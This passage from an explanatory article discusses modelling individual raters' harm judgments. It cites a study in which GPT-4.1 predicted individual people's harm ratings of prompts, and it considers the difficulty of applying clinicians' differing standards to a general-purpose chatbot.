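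**Modelling each rater** preserves the most information. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They showed GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead.

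Some of that improvement may come from learning how severely each person rates rather than what they value. The raters were members of the American public judging users' prompts, so the result may not apply to clinicians grading chatbot responses. A method that predicts individual raters better isn't necessarily a better basis for a policy that has to serve all of them.

A developer with a model of each rater could calculate how a chatbot scores under every clinician's standard and look for responses that nearly all clinicians accept. For the remaining responses, the developer would still have to decide whose standard applies to which user. Jafari and colleagues note that this is especially difficult for a general-purpose chatbot, because the next user could be casually asking about coping strategies or could be in acute crisis.
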